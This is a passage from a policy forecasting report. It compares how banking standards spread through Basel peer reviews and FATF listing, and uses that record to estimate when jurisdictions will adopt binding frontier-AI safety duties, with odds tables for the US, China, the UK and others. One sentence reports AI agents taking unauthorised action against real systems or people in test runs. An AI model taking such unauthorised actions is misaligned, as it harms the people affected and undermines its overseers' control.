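China would probably have made some of its corrections without the review, because two of the four notices, and part of a third, implemented Basel texts that the Committee had issued in June and July 2012, too late for China's original rules. The Committee says only that the notices were based "in part" on the review.

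The total is also a poor measure of how important the deviations are. In the Chinese list, a missing clarification and a lapsed capital floor each count as one deviation. The Committee runs the programme, so it has an interest in a large total.

Even if the total is heavily discounted, the reviews would still have achieved something. Suppose members corrected 1,000 of the 1,200 deviations, one in ten of these corrections mattered, and members would have made half of the important ones anyway. The reviews would then have produced 50 important corrections, or two to three for each set of rules. These proportions are only illustrative, because nobody has published the real ones. But the count leaves out anything a country fixed before the review because it knew reviewers were coming.

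The best evidence of causation is that China issued all four notices on the last day that counted, so the review probably influenced at least the date. A stronger test is possible because the capital reviews took place at different times, from October 2012 to December 2016. A researcher could count how often countries amended their capital rules in the six months before their own cut-off date, and compare this with amendments in countries whose reviews were still years away. A clear excess would show that the reviews had an effect, though some of the extra amendments might be corrections that countries would have made later anyway.

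For now, it seems very likely that the reviews made many technical corrections happen sooner, and likely that they led to some that would not have happened otherwise. There is little sign that they made any country give up a deviation its legislature wanted.

### Public adoption tables

The Basel Committee also publishes an online dashboard that colour-codes each member's progress on each standard. It uses information from the members and links to their domestic rules. The dashboard is cheap to run and very useful to a forecaster, but it's hard to find a case where it made a country adopt a standard faster.

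In the year to September 2026, one more member adopted the standard on banks' investments in funds, and two adopted parts of the disclosure rules. There is no evidence that the dashboard prompted these steps. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all fell years behind schedule on final Basel III, even though their delays were public. A dashboard may even make it easier to delay, because each government can see that its competitors haven't adopted the rules either.

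This kind of table makes it harder for a country to falsely claim that it has adopted a standard. It is probably best used to decide when a peer review can begin.

### Reviews by the IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Stability Board

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess supervision as well as rules, so they can find problems that RCAP reviewers do not examine, such as a supervisor that lacks independence from the government. The IMF found that Japan's banking regulation and supervision had improved significantly since its previous assessment. But Japan was introducing Basel III and reforming its supervision in those years, so the improvements are weak evidence that the earlier assessment had an effect.

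The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators and the bodies that write international standards. Its members must undergo peer reviews, which cover either one country's system or one subject across many countries. The reviewers rely partly on earlier IMF assessments, so a critical peer review and a critical IMF assessment of the same country may not be independent evidence.

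Svetiev (2023), in *Transnational Peer Review for Regulating Financial Stability*, examines three disputes between Australia and international bodies of this kind. In the first, the IMF repeatedly objected that Australia's finance minister, the Treasurer, could give written directions to the country's bank supervisor. In 2019 it graded Australia "materially non-compliant" on the independence of supervisors. The government refused to change the law, arguing that ministers need some control over an agency they answer for in Parliament and that no minister had ever used the power. The supervisor sided with the IMF.

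In the second dispute, the IMF wanted banks to pay in advance into a fund that would protect depositors. In Australia, the government pays depositors when a bank fails and then recovers the money from the bank's remaining assets. If these aren't enough, it can charge the other banks. The IMF thinks this arrangement encourages banks to take risks at taxpayers' expense. Australia's own financial regulators supported a fund in 2013, and the government was considering one. The next government passed the question to an inquiry, where both large and small banks opposed the fund. The inquiry advised against it, and the government agreed.

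In both disputes, foreign critics had a domestic ally but still failed to bring about the change they wanted. In the first, the change would have taken power away from a minister. In the second, it would have cost every bank money, and Svetiev found no sign that depositors or taxpayers had made submissions supporting it.

The third dispute concerned extra capital for banks whose failure would endanger the national economy. The Basel Committee expected members to have such a requirement by January 2016. Australia met that date, requiring one extra percentage point from its four largest banks. Other countries had chosen between 1 and 5.5 points. The Australian supervisor later proposed raising these banks' total capital by another four to five points, but settled on three. As of Svetiev's article, no international team had reviewed Australia's version. An agreed date and comparison with other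 countries may therefore have been enough to get a rule adopted, but not to settle how strict it would be.

Svetiev chose these cases because Australia had resisted recommendations, so they can't show how often countries accept them. Svetiev also sees some value in the disputes because they forced the government to explain its choices. That may well be right, but a government can explain its choices without closing any gaps.

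Assessors with a broad remit can also miss the biggest problem. In 2006 the IMF judged Ireland's financial system well placed to cope with a fall in house prices. Two years later, house prices had fallen and Ireland had to guarantee its banks' debts.

### Lists that investors read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, can do much more damage to a country than the Basel Committee can. It has 40 recommendations on subjects such as checking bank customers' identities. Assessors grade a country's laws against each one and separately judge whether the laws work.

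A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" and set an action plan with deadlines, and assessors visit before the country can come off. The FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018 and removed it in October 2022, after it had completed 34 required steps. The FATF also keeps a "black list" of a few countries, such as North Korea and Iran, and asks its members to take measures against them.

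Banks use these lists to decide which customers need extra checks and which are not worth serving. The best-known estimate of what grey-listing costs a country comes from an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). It covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and uses a machine-learning method to choose which other influences on investment to control for. Kida and Paetzold estimate that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

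This estimate is very large and may be too high. A country with weak financial laws often has other problems that worry investors, and even a good method may not fully separate their effects from the effect of listing. A 2016 study of international bank payments by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect: the number of payments that listed countries received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number they sent did not change. The two studies measure different things, but both suggest that listing harms countries economically.

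A cost is useful only if it changes policy. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries were faster than others to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard. Morse attributes this to pressure from banks and investors, and to governments' fear of that pressure. The comparison is imperfect because listed countries started with worse laws and so had more left to pass. In those years, the FATF generally considered a country for listing if it had failed at least 10 of the 16 most important recommendations. Still, listed countries can be compared with unlisted ones, while the Basel reviews have no such comparison group.

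Countries also improve without being listed. FATF's *Mexico's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2023) reports that in June 2023 the FATF raised two of Mexico's 40 grades from "partially compliant" to "largely compliant", which left Mexico with one of the top two grades on 34 recommendations. Six months later the Basel Committee lowered Mexico's liquidity grade, and Mexican authorities said they would not change the rule. The threat of listing may explain the difference. But Mexico also took seven years to get the two higher grades, and better controls on money laundering did not raise the government's borrowing costs.

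### Paper compliance and unequal treatment

Critics object that listing mainly produces new laws, because a government can pass a law much faster than it can train investigators or win convictions. The FATF's own figures support this objection. In April 2022, it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. For identifying the real owners of companies, 52% had the necessary laws, but only 9% met the standard for applying them effectively. On the adoption ladder, the pressure moved many countries to the fourth rung but few to the fifth.

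In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients ask for proper proof of identity, as international standards require. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms around the world, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Years of outside pressure on the havens may be one reason.

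Critics also object that the FATF mainly lists weaker states. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest grade on identifying companies' owners, but it has never listed the country. In 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and generally to leave out the poorest. This addresses part of the objection, but investors still can't easily avoid the largest economies, even if they are listed.

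The American case also shows that a country can reverse a correction after its grade improves. The FATF raised the country's grade in March 2024, after the United States began to require most companies to report their owners to the Treasury. A year later, the Treasury exempted American companies from this requirement.

### Matching the method to the gap

A confidential draft with a fixed cut-off date has the best record of closing technical gaps that a regulator can correct alone. It needs a later follow-up because a gap can widen or a government can undo a correction. For gaps with political support, public listing is the only method with good evidence that it imposes a cost, and it works only against countries that investors can afford to avoid. There is only weak evidence that any of these methods changes what firms do, so anyone who wants that result has to test firms directly, as Findley,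 Nielson and Sharman did.

| Mechanism | Type of gap reduced | Strength of evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel peer review with a cut-off date | Technical gaps that regulators can correct themselves | Moderate: many corrections and telling dates, but no comparison group | The EU's exceptions |
| Basel follow-up review | Detects gaps that have widened; little sign that it closes them | Weak: two main cases, no higher grade | Mexico kept its rule after a lower grade |
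| Countries' own follow-up reports | Some remaining technical gaps | Weak: the Committee does not check them | Nothing new from the United States for 2016 or 2018 |
| Public adoption dashboard | False or vague claims of adoption; no clear effect on delay | Weak | Delays to final Basel III in the EU, United Kingdom and United States |
| Financial Stability Board peer review | Unclear; may prompt debate at home | Very weak | Its reviewers rely partly on earlier IMF findings |
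| IMF and World Bank assessment | Can expose weak supervision as well as missing rules | Weak: mostly individual cases | Australia refused the same advice in 2012 and 2019 |
| FATF public listing | Missing laws in countries that depend on foreign banks and investors | Fairly strong for new laws, weak for their enforcement | Laws that don't work in practice; no listing of the United States |

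## Checking how far the banking record applies to AI

The figures in the earlier sections describe banks and their supervisors. Before using a four-year lag or a 33% leakage rate to predict how AI rules will fare, a forecaster should ask what caused that figure in banking and whether the same cause exists in AI. Several people have proposed treating AI more like banking, but they mean different parts of the banking system.

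### What people have borrowed from Basel

As chair of the Basel Committee, Pablo Hernández de Cos told the Financial Times in January 2024 that governments could not solve the problems AI poses without a common international agreement, and that they could "to a certain extent leverage from this experience" of coordinating on financial stability. His remarks, which Prakash (2024) reports in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*, cited banking as an example of cooperation but did not propose any particular rule or institution. Three months later, in *Managing AI in banking*, Hernández de Cos (2024) discussed only banks' own use of AI and argued that supervisors could manage the risks if they adapted and worked together.

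A case study of the Basel Accords, written to inform standards for AI and biosecurity, attributes the Basel Committee's agreement to years of consultation, a permanent secretariat, and a small first group of members that was home to most of the world's bank capital. The author was still unenthusiastic about pushing for a Basel-like AI standard soon, because people agree much less about the dangers of AI than about the dangers of bank failures.

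Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows far more from banking regulation. This paper from the machine-learning conference ICML proposes an early-warning system for the models that AI companies use internally. Companies and testers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to expert groups with response plans ready. Six parts of Basel III have counterparts in the design. For example, riskier models would need more testing and outside audits, just as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Controls would also tighten whenever capabilities were rising quickly across the industry. Each country would run the scheme through its own authority, and a public dashboard would track progress, though dashboards have done little to speed up adoption in banking. The paper contains no experiments, so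 it offers no evidence yet that the design would work.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, took their model from aviation, shipping and the FATF's work on money laundering, not from Basel. A new international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, after checking their laws and their ability to enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In the stronger version, a country has to put these trade restrictions into its own law before the organisation will certify it, so enforcement becomes the default. Basel has no comparable penalty, so its record can't show how well one would work, and the FATF's record is a better guide.

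### The case against a Basel for AI

The Global City's *AI in financial services* (2026) sets out the opposite view, held by the International Regulatory Strategy Group, which speaks for Britain's financial industry. The group considers hard global rules for AI impractical. Basel covers one kind of business, while AI has uses in every sector. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans already has to follow lending rules. Detailed AI rules may also be out of date by the time they are written. The group prefers shared definitions and compatible supervision under existing law.

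The point about existing law is persuasive for a bank's loan software, the report's subject, but much less so for the developers of the most capable models. No lending rule requires anyone to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The group's members would also benefit from fewer new rules. The group's warning about outdated rules is harder to dismiss, and it applies to the most capable models at least as much as to loan software.

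Verdict collected reactions to Hernández de Cos's comparison. Suneet Muru, an analyst at GlobalData, objected that financial regulators had been protecting the system from shocks such as the pandemic, while AI regulators are trying to control a development that mostly helps the economy. This distinction is weak, since capital rules restrain bank lending even though it helps the economy too. Luke Budka of the agency Definition pointed out that people can run open models on their own computers whatever their government decides. This is a real difference from banking, and it matters mainly for arbitrage.

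### No agreed measure

Bank regulators in different countries argue about the same number, the capital ratio. AI regulators have no equivalent. Mehta lists this first among the points where the analogy with banking fails, because capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check.

Mehta's proposed measure of testing shows the difficulty. It multiplies each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access to the model, and adds the results. The access weights, which Mehta calls placeholders, run from 1.0 for full access to the model's internals down to 0.2 for a tester who can only send it prompts. Suppose a company's own team tests a model for 1,000 hours with full access and an independence weight of 0.3, and an outside institute spends 1,000 hours sending prompts with an independence weight of 1. The score is 300 + 200, or 500. If one country sets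 the weight for prompt-only access at 0.4 instead, the same testing scores 700 there.

Countries can manipulate risk weights in the same way, but bank regulators can check a risk weight against decades of loan defaults. Nobody has a comparable record of severe AI accidents, so reviewers couldn't easily show that 0.4 was too generous. *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a forum post, proposes making AI companies hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models act against their developers' intentions. This proposal has the same problem, because someone would first have to estimate that risk.

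This difference should increase divergence and make it harder to detect. It also leaves companies more room to choose the most favourable method within a rule, as the German banks did. AI rules would probably earn top grades much less often than bank capital rules do. But the Basel Committee existed for more than thirteen years before it agreed on a ratio, so the lack of a measure for AI may partly reflect how new the field is.

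### Few developers in few countries

The United States and China build most of the leading models, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The study examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none imposed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. (The study treats evaluation separately from risk assessment, which South Korea's law does require.)

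The banking record may overstate how much countries without a frontier developer would resist shared AI standards. EU legislators weakened Basel III to protect local banks and borrowers, but these countries have few local firms to protect from the severe-risk duty. Their legislators may also see little reason to hurry, since the companies concerned are abroad. The weaker resistance and the lack of urgency could roughly cancel out.

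If 60% of countries had the duty in force but the American federal government and China did not, the adoption rate would be a poor guide to the rules for frontier AI development, most of which takes place in those two countries. Other countries may also wait for those two to act, as they waited for the United States on market risk rules, and this widens the range of likely outcomes.

In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on models for AI governance, Christina Parajon Skinner observes that the FATF has had more trouble than Basel getting countries to comply. One reason is that money laundering happens in many more places than big international banking does, including places with little capacity to enforce rules. Rules on training frontier models resemble Basel's in this respect because few countries have to act, while rules on the misuse of downloadable models are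 closer to the FATF's because the users could be anywhere.

### Supervisors without powers

The Basel Committee's members were already supervising banks when they joined. They could demand a bank's records, send in examiners and, in some countries, write binding rules without a new law. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five authorities in their study had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Mehta proposes giving the American part of the early-warning system to two Commerce Department agencies, but neither can currently require companies to report AI incidents.

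A country in this position has to pass a law and build an authority before it can reach the fifth rung of the adoption ladder, where companies demonstrably follow the rule. Even the EU and South Korea put off penalties for at least a year, so enforcement should come at least a year after a rule takes effect. Existing powers don't guarantee speed, though, since American bank regulators had them and still fell almost four years behind.

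*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body that would write and enforce rules for AI companies under government supervision, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. The body could pay its staff market wages, which could ease the shortage of experts, but it would also give companies more influence over their own rules. Online-safety regulators are a closer match for the Basel Committee, because several countries already have them. Tech Policy Press' *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* suggests that these regulators coordinate what they expect of the companies they all oversee, as Committee members do.

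### Economic and military rivalry

Economic rivalry alone doesn't distinguish AI from banking. *Strong together*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, acknowledges that a regulator may be tempted to lower requirements to give domestic banks an advantage. A column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reports that Miran, a Federal Reserve governor, has questioned the extra capital requirement for the most important global banks. The column says it's too early to tell whether American rules will be incompatible with Basel III.

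AI regulation raises military concerns that bank capital rules largely don't. A government gives up no weapon by making its banks safer, but it may fear that slowing its AI companies will help a rival's armed forces. Trager and colleagues add that inspections could reveal technical secrets. They note that the great powers share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states, which helps the international nuclear inspectorate function. The powers' interests in AI regulation diverge more, which is one reason the proposal leaves out military AI. But these governments also share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and keeping dangerous models away from small groups, so rivalry needn't rule out every agreement.

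The most likely effect is that some countries never adopt a standard, though the constant-rate model assumes that all eventually will. If a quarter never do, a standard that would have reached 60% of countries after three years reaches 45% instead, and it can never reach more than 75%.

### Market access

A large market can make its rules apply to foreign companies. The United States, for example, can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards. The AI Act works similarly, so an AI company that wants European customers should benefit less from being based abroad than the foreign bank branches in London did.

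It is less clear whether the rest of the world benefits. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation, so the EU's rules need not spread. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The industry group lends some support to the second argument, complaining in its report that financial firms find it impractical to run different versions of their AI systems in different jurisdictions. For the severe-risk duty, whether other countries benefit probably depends on the requirement. Tests done for Europe also cover the same model sold elsewhere, but a company can still publish the results only where it has to.

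Threatening to deny market access won't stop a company from withholding a product, and it does little to control weights that anyone can download. The threat is also not easy to use against the United States, because much of the world relies on its models.

### No crisis like 2008

Bank failures led to the Basel Committee and its peer reviews, and gave governments a shared idea of what to prevent. Schwab and colleagues report that Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that meaningful global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

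In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in nineteen cases across ten test runs. Specialists noticed these warnings, but the cases did far less damage than a banking crisis does.

Without a crisis, countries will probably adopt AI safety standards more slowly than they adopted the banking rules made soon after the 2008 financial crisis. Final Basel III would therefore be a better guide than the 30-day liquidity requirement, which members adopted much faster while the crisis was still recent. An AI crisis would probably speed up adoption, but if governments had not yet agreed on a standard, each might write its own emergency law. Rules would then arrive sooner but differ more between countries.

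### A four-year lag at AI's speed

OpenAI released GPT-4 about ten weeks after the deadline for final Basel III, and it had released GPT-6 by the time the American agencies were preparing to vote on their version. Mehta estimates that a cycle of AI progress lasts weeks to quarters, while a credit cycle lasts several years. If an AI cycle lasts six months, a four-year lag covers eight of them.

AI agents' scores on one test rose sharply in a fraction of that time. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index measures paid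 work, not dangerous abilities, which may improve faster or slower.

With AI, long lags in adoption themselves tend to cause divergence when a rule's threshold is based on a model's score on a test of ability. Suppose governments had agreed in October 2025 that any model scoring above 20% on such a test needed an outside audit. No model would have scored that high then, so the rule would have applied only to exceptional future models. In a country that put it into force thirteen months later, it would have covered at least three models. In a country that did so in late 2029, it might cover every model on sale, including small free ones. That country's government would then have to audit them all or raise the threshold, and it would have a good reason to raise it, since the rule was meant for exceptional models. By contrast, a country could adopt Basel I's 8% minimum years late and still get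 much the same protection.

**Thresholds based on computing power.** These can fail in the opposite direction, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. If T is the number of operations that a given ability requires today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

operations required = T ÷ gᵗ

With g = 3, an illustrative figure, the computation required for a given ability falls 81-fold in four years. An ability that once took 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would then take about 1.2 × 10²³, so a model could have it while staying far below the threshold. Meanwhile, larger training budgets push a growing number of ordinary models above it. Trager and colleagues, who used 10²⁴ as an example in 2023, said that regulators would have to adjust the number over time. Existing laws already set different thresholds, and a model that took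 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train is above the EU's but below California's.

Mehta addresses this with a measure that changes as the industry does. The score for how much harm a model could spread is C × A × R, where C is the effective computing power behind the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. But if a new system is twice as autonomous as the previous leader, an older model's A might fall from 0.8 to 0.4, halving its score even though the model is no safer. Mehta also proposes immediate controls for any model that crosses a danger threshold declared in advance, but that threshold would be fixed and would again need updating.

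Governments could instead let an expert body change the numbers without a new law in each country. This would make updates faster, but Skinner warns that standards from unelected officials raise more questions about legitimacy the stricter they become. A general duty to assess severe risks goes out of date more slowly than any number, but it gives countries and companies more freedom to interpret it.

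Some legislatures have acted quickly despite fast AI progress. The EU and South Korea had severe-risk duties in force within about twenty months of the Seoul commitments. By comparison, the deadline for final Basel III was still years away twenty months after the Committee published its main text. But work on the EU and South Korean laws had begun before Seoul, and the other five jurisdictions in the earlier comparison still have no such duty in force. The two quick adopters are therefore weak evidence of how long the others will take.

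### Adjusting the banking figures

The sizes of the adjustments in this table are judgements, because nobody has the data to estimate them. They apply to the banking starting points: 40% to 80% of jurisdictions with a rule in force three years after the deadline, about 80% of adopters with a top grade after review, and leakage of up to a third. The adjustments for weak supervisors, rivalry and the absence of a crisis overlap, since all three help explain why a legislature hasn't acted. Applying each in full would count some of the same delay more than once.

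| Difference from banking | Direction | Rough size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure | More divergence; more arbitrage within a rule | Share of adopters with a faithful rule falls from about 80% to perhaps 40% | High on direction, low on size |
| Few developers in few countries | Less resistance but less urgency elsewhere; more waiting for the leaders | No net change in average lag; wider range, with separate forecasts for the United States and China | Medium |
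| No supervisors with inspection powers | Longer lag, especially before enforcement | 1 to 2 years longer where a country needs a new authority; at least 1 more year before enforcement | Medium |
| Military and economic rivalry | More countries that never adopt | 10 to 20 percentage points off the share after three years | Medium on direction, low on size |
| Market access as a lever | Less relocation; more withheld products | Relocation well below the one-third leakage in London; no figure for withheld products | Medium, but low for open-weight models |
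| No crisis comparable to 2008 | Longer lag until a crisis, then a shorter one with more divergence | Lower half of the 40% to 80% range before a crisis, upper half for standards agreed soon after one | Medium |
| Fast growth in capability | More divergence in numerical thresholds | Expect a fixed number to need changing within about 2 years | High on direction, medium on size |

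## Making the forecast

A full forecast takes a base rate from banking, then adjusts it for each country's politics and for the ways AI differs from banking. The probabilities below are this report's own estimates as of 6 December 2026. Most of the adjustments are judgements, so the report shows the arithmetic to let a reader who disagrees with one number replace it and see what changes.

### The question and what settles it

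The forecast covers whether a jurisdiction will have a binding duty on developers to publish and follow a safety framework in force on the last day of 2027, 2028 and 2030. California's law is a good model for this duty. In the passage METR quotes, it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

The table lists publication in a separate column because the AI Act doesn't require it. A jurisdiction counts as an adopter once its severe-risk duty is in force, even if it doesn't require publication, just as a Basel reviewer would treat a country that had copied all but one requirement as an adopter with a deviation.

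These rules settle the doubtful cases:

- The official gazette or statute book decides.
- The text must oblige developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and to follow a documented process for limiting them.
- A licensing law counts if a developer has to show this to get the licence. A law under which only the government tests models does not.
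- Voluntary accords and guidelines don't count, nor do executive orders that only instruct government agencies.
- State laws don't count for the US federal government.
- A law that a court has suspended on the date doesn't count. A law with its fines on hold does.

### Fast or slow standards

The fitted banking rates range from 0.59 per year for the revised credit-risk rule to about 0.15 for the market-risk rule. The slower rate is the better starting point for AI because in frontier AI, as in the business the market-risk rule covers, large companies compete across borders and governments watch what the United States does. There is also no recent crisis pressing legislatures to act.

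The AI record so far is also weak evidence for the slow rate. No government has a deadline for the severe-risk duty, so time is counted from the nearest substitute, the companies' own deadline of February 2025. After 1.8 years, 1 − exp(−0.15 × 1.8), or 24%, of jurisdictions would have the duty in force under the slow rate, compared with 65% under the fast rate. The actual figure is two out of seven, or 29%. If the fast rate applied and the seven decided independently, the chance of two or fewer having the duty in force would be about 5%.

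Under the constant-rate model, the chance that a jurisdiction now without the duty will have it by a given date depends only on the time left until that date. For each of the five jurisdictions without it, the chance is 15% by the end of 2027, 27% by the end of 2028 and 46% by the end of 2030.

### The United States in full

Adjustments are easier to apply to odds than to probabilities, because multiplying odds cannot produce a probability above 100%. If p is the probability of adoption, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so 27% becomes 0.27 ÷ 0.73, or 0.37. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster multiplies the odds by a factor above one if it makes adoption more likely and below one if less likely. The final odds are then converted back to a probability using p = odds ÷ (1 + odds).

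The checklist of predictors starts with who would lose from a rule and whether they had a say in it. Here the developers wrote most of the standard, and the largest already have to follow it in California. Before the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring outside safety audits, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Their acceptance has limits, as the California law shows, but it raises the odds of adoption a little.

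*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills now before Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside companies and hold models to federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, so passing it might not resolve the forecast question as a yes. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overall, doubling the odds of a yes seems about right.

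Trump's opposition to strong regulation, together with rivalry with China, cuts the odds by more than half until a new president takes office in January 2029. After that, the cut is much smaller.

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, so it would have to become law by the end of June 2027 to count at the end of 2028. A plain duty to write and follow a framework could start sooner, as California's did about three months after the governor signed the law.

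| Step | End-2027 | End-2028 | End-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, as odds | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Companies largely accept the duty | × 1.3 | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| Bills drafted, new majority in Congress | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| President's opposition, rivalry with China | × 0.4 | × 0.4 | × 0.8 |
| New regulator and delayed start | × 0.3 | × 0.6 | × 0.9 |
| Resulting odds | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.59 |
| Probability | 5% | 19% | 61% |

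Multiplying the factors assumes that each adds something the others don't, which is only roughly true, so it helps to check the result another way. If Congress has a 45% chance of passing a bill with the duty in time, the bill has a 50% chance of becoming law once it reaches the president, and its duties then have a 70% chance of applying before the end of 2028, the combined probability is about 16%. The table below uses 18% for the end of 2028 and 60% for the end of 2030.

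The same arithmetic updates the forecast when news arrives. The House might be three times as likely to pass a bill containing the duty if the duty will be in force by the end of 2028 than if it won't. In that case, House passage would raise the odds from 0.22 to 0.66 and the probability from 18% to 40%.

A separate risk is that Congress or a court removes the state laws. In June, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and included a similar override (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls a remarkable shift. The chance that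 California's duty has been removed by the end of 2028 is roughly 12%. In perhaps two thirds of those cases a federal duty would replace it, so the chance that developers end up with neither is about 4%.

### The other six jurisdictions

The ranges in the table come from halving and doubling the odds. For China, they come from dividing and multiplying the odds by three, because outsiders get less warning of what Chinese regulators will do. The last column gives the chance that a law in force at the end of 2030 also requires developers to publish their frameworks.

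| Jurisdiction | End-2027 | End-2028 | End-2030 | End-2030, with publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (already in force) | 98% (96–99) | 96% (92–98) | 92% (85–96) | 23% |
| South Korea (already in force) | 97% (94–98) | 94% (89–97) | 88% (79–94) | 18% |
| United States (federal) | 5% (3–10) | 18% (10–31) | 60% (43–75) | 45% |
| China | 10% (4–25) | 22% (9–46) | 42% (19–68) | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 3% (2–6) | 14% (8–25) | 38% (23–55) | 23% |
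| Japan | 2% (1–4) | 7% (4–13) | 22% (12–36) | 11% |
| India | 1% (0.5–2) | 4% (2–8) | 12% (6–21) | 6% |

The EU and South Korea could still repeal or weaken their rules. The figures assume a 2% chance each year that the EU repeals or suspends the duty. That chance is low because legislators could easily have postponed the duty in 2026, when they postponed other parts of the AI Act, but they didn't. The Commission is much more likely to raise the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which it can do without a new law. There is around a 40% chance that it does so by the end of 2028. For South Korea, the figures assume a 3% chance of repeal each year, and there is perhaps a 60% chance that its regulator can impose fines by the end of 2027.

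Britain has no bill yet and waited for the United States on bank rules, so its forecast depends on the American one. If the federal duty is in force by the end of 2030, Britain has perhaps a 50% chance of having one too, and otherwise a 20% chance. Given a 60% chance of the federal duty, Britain's overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. For Japan, the corresponding chances are 30% and 10%, which give 22% overall. They are lower because Japan has only just chosen a law built on cooperation instead of penalties.

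China is the hardest to forecast. Its ministries can issue binding measures without a new statute, and the 2023 rules on generative AI took effect about four months after the draft was released. Seventeen Chinese developers have also pledged to define "realistic safety risk baselines", according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories at Seoul had published a framework. If Beijing imposes the duty, it will more likely require companies to file their frameworks with a regulator than to publish them.

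India has voluntary guidelines, no developer at the frontier and little reason to go first.

The 2030 estimates add up to 3.5 expected adopters out of seven, or 51%. The slow banking rate, counted from February 2025, would give 59%. The gap of eight percentage points is a little smaller than the 10 to 20 points expected from rivalry alone, mainly because of the pace of American politics since September. If that pace slows, the American, British and Japanese estimates would all be too high.

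### Which provisions will be weakened

Supporters of a bill often have to give up some of its provisions to get it passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes a law that lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The provisions most at risk are those that would add to developers' costs.

The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all have laws with some version of the duty, which gives a rough base rate. Only Illinois requires outside audits by statute. Four of the five laws require companies to report serious incidents. The AEI think-tank study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting as something all three state laws cover, and the EU's AI Act also requires it. South Korea instead asks developers for a system to monitor and respond to incidents.

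With only five laws, the raw shares of 20% and 80% are too extreme to use as forecasts. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary law with the provision and one without, so if k of n laws contain a provision, the chance that the next one does is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The next law therefore has a 2 ÷ 7 chance of requiring audits and a 71% chance of leaving them out. For incident reporting, the chance of inclusion is 5 ÷ 7 and the chance of omission is 29%. These estimates still give the five laws too much weight as evidence, because the rule treats them as independent and New York borrowed heavily from California.

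| Provision | What counts as weakened | Chance in the next national law |
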